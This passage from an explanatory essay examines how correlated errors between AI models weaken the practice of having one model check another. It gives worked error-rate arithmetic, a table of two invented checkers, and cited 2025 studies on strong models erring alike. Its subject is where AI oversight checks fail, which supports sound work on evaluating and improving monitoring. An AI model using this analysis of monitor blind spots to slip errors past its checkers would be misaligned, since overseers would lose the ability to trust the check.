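Better models may therefore reduce undetected errors by less than they reduce each model's own errors. Suppose two models' error rates each fall from 10 to 5 percent, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The checker then catches 38 percent of the first model's errors instead of 63 percent, and undetected errors fall only from 3.7 to 3.1 per 100 cases.

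*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models than between weaker ones, and also between models that shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also concluded that strong models think alike, and that this makes AI oversight less effective. A company that picks the two highest-scoring models, one to do the work and one to check it, may therefore be choosing a pair that makes unusually similar errors.

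The published measurements can't be used directly as r in the formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* mainly measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions when both are wrong. Suppose that figure is 60 percent and each model errs 10 percent of the time. The value of the check still depends heavily on r. If r is 0, the models give the same wrong answer in 0.6 percent of cases, and comparing their answers would expose 94 percent of the first model's errors. If r is 0.5, they give the same wrong answer in 3.3 percent of cases, and the comparison would expose 67 percent. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong models always agree, so the first formula applies unchanged.

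Judging by these results, using a checker from another developer should lower the correlation, but a different checker isn't automatically better. The table compares two invented checkers reviewing the work of a first model that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| | Accurate but similar | Weaker but different |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's own error rate | 5 percent | 20 percent |
| r with the first model | 0.5 | 0.1 |
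| Share of errors caught | 62 percent | 68 percent |
| Correct answers wrongly questioned, per 100 cases | 1.2 | 17 |

The weaker checker catches slightly more errors but raises 14 times as many false alarms. Experience with CAD suggests that this design will fail if a person has to review every objection. It makes more sense where disagreements take little effort to settle, for example by running a test.

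Using different models also can't remove correlation that comes from the cases themselves. Suppose 80 percent of cases are easy, with a 1 percent error rate, and 20 percent are hard, with a 46 percent error rate. Each model is again wrong 10 percent of the time overall. Even if the two models err independently within each group, r is 0.36, because both do badly on the hard cases. The checker catches 58 percent of the first model's errors, rather than the 90 percent it would catch if their errors were independent across all cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some questions are harder than others and that its measures treat all wrong answers alike, so some of the similarity it found may come from shared difficulty. The same arithmetic applies to human checkers, such as two surgeons who find the same patients difficult.

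The remedy most likely to work for hard cases is to give the checker information that the first model didn't have. For example, the checker could run a piece of code instead of predicting the result from reading it, or check a factual claim against the original document instead of relying on what both models learned in training. This argument is based more on how such tools work than on measured correlations between models' errors. If both models rely on the same faulty tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, they will still make the same mistakes.

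An organisation can measure the overlap for its own pair of models by running both on cases with known answers and counting how many of the first model's errors the checker accepts. As with planted errors for human checkers, about 100 errors are enough for a rough estimate. The organisation needs to repeat the test whenever it replaces either model, since a new version can be more accurate on its own and still catch fewer of the other's mistakes.
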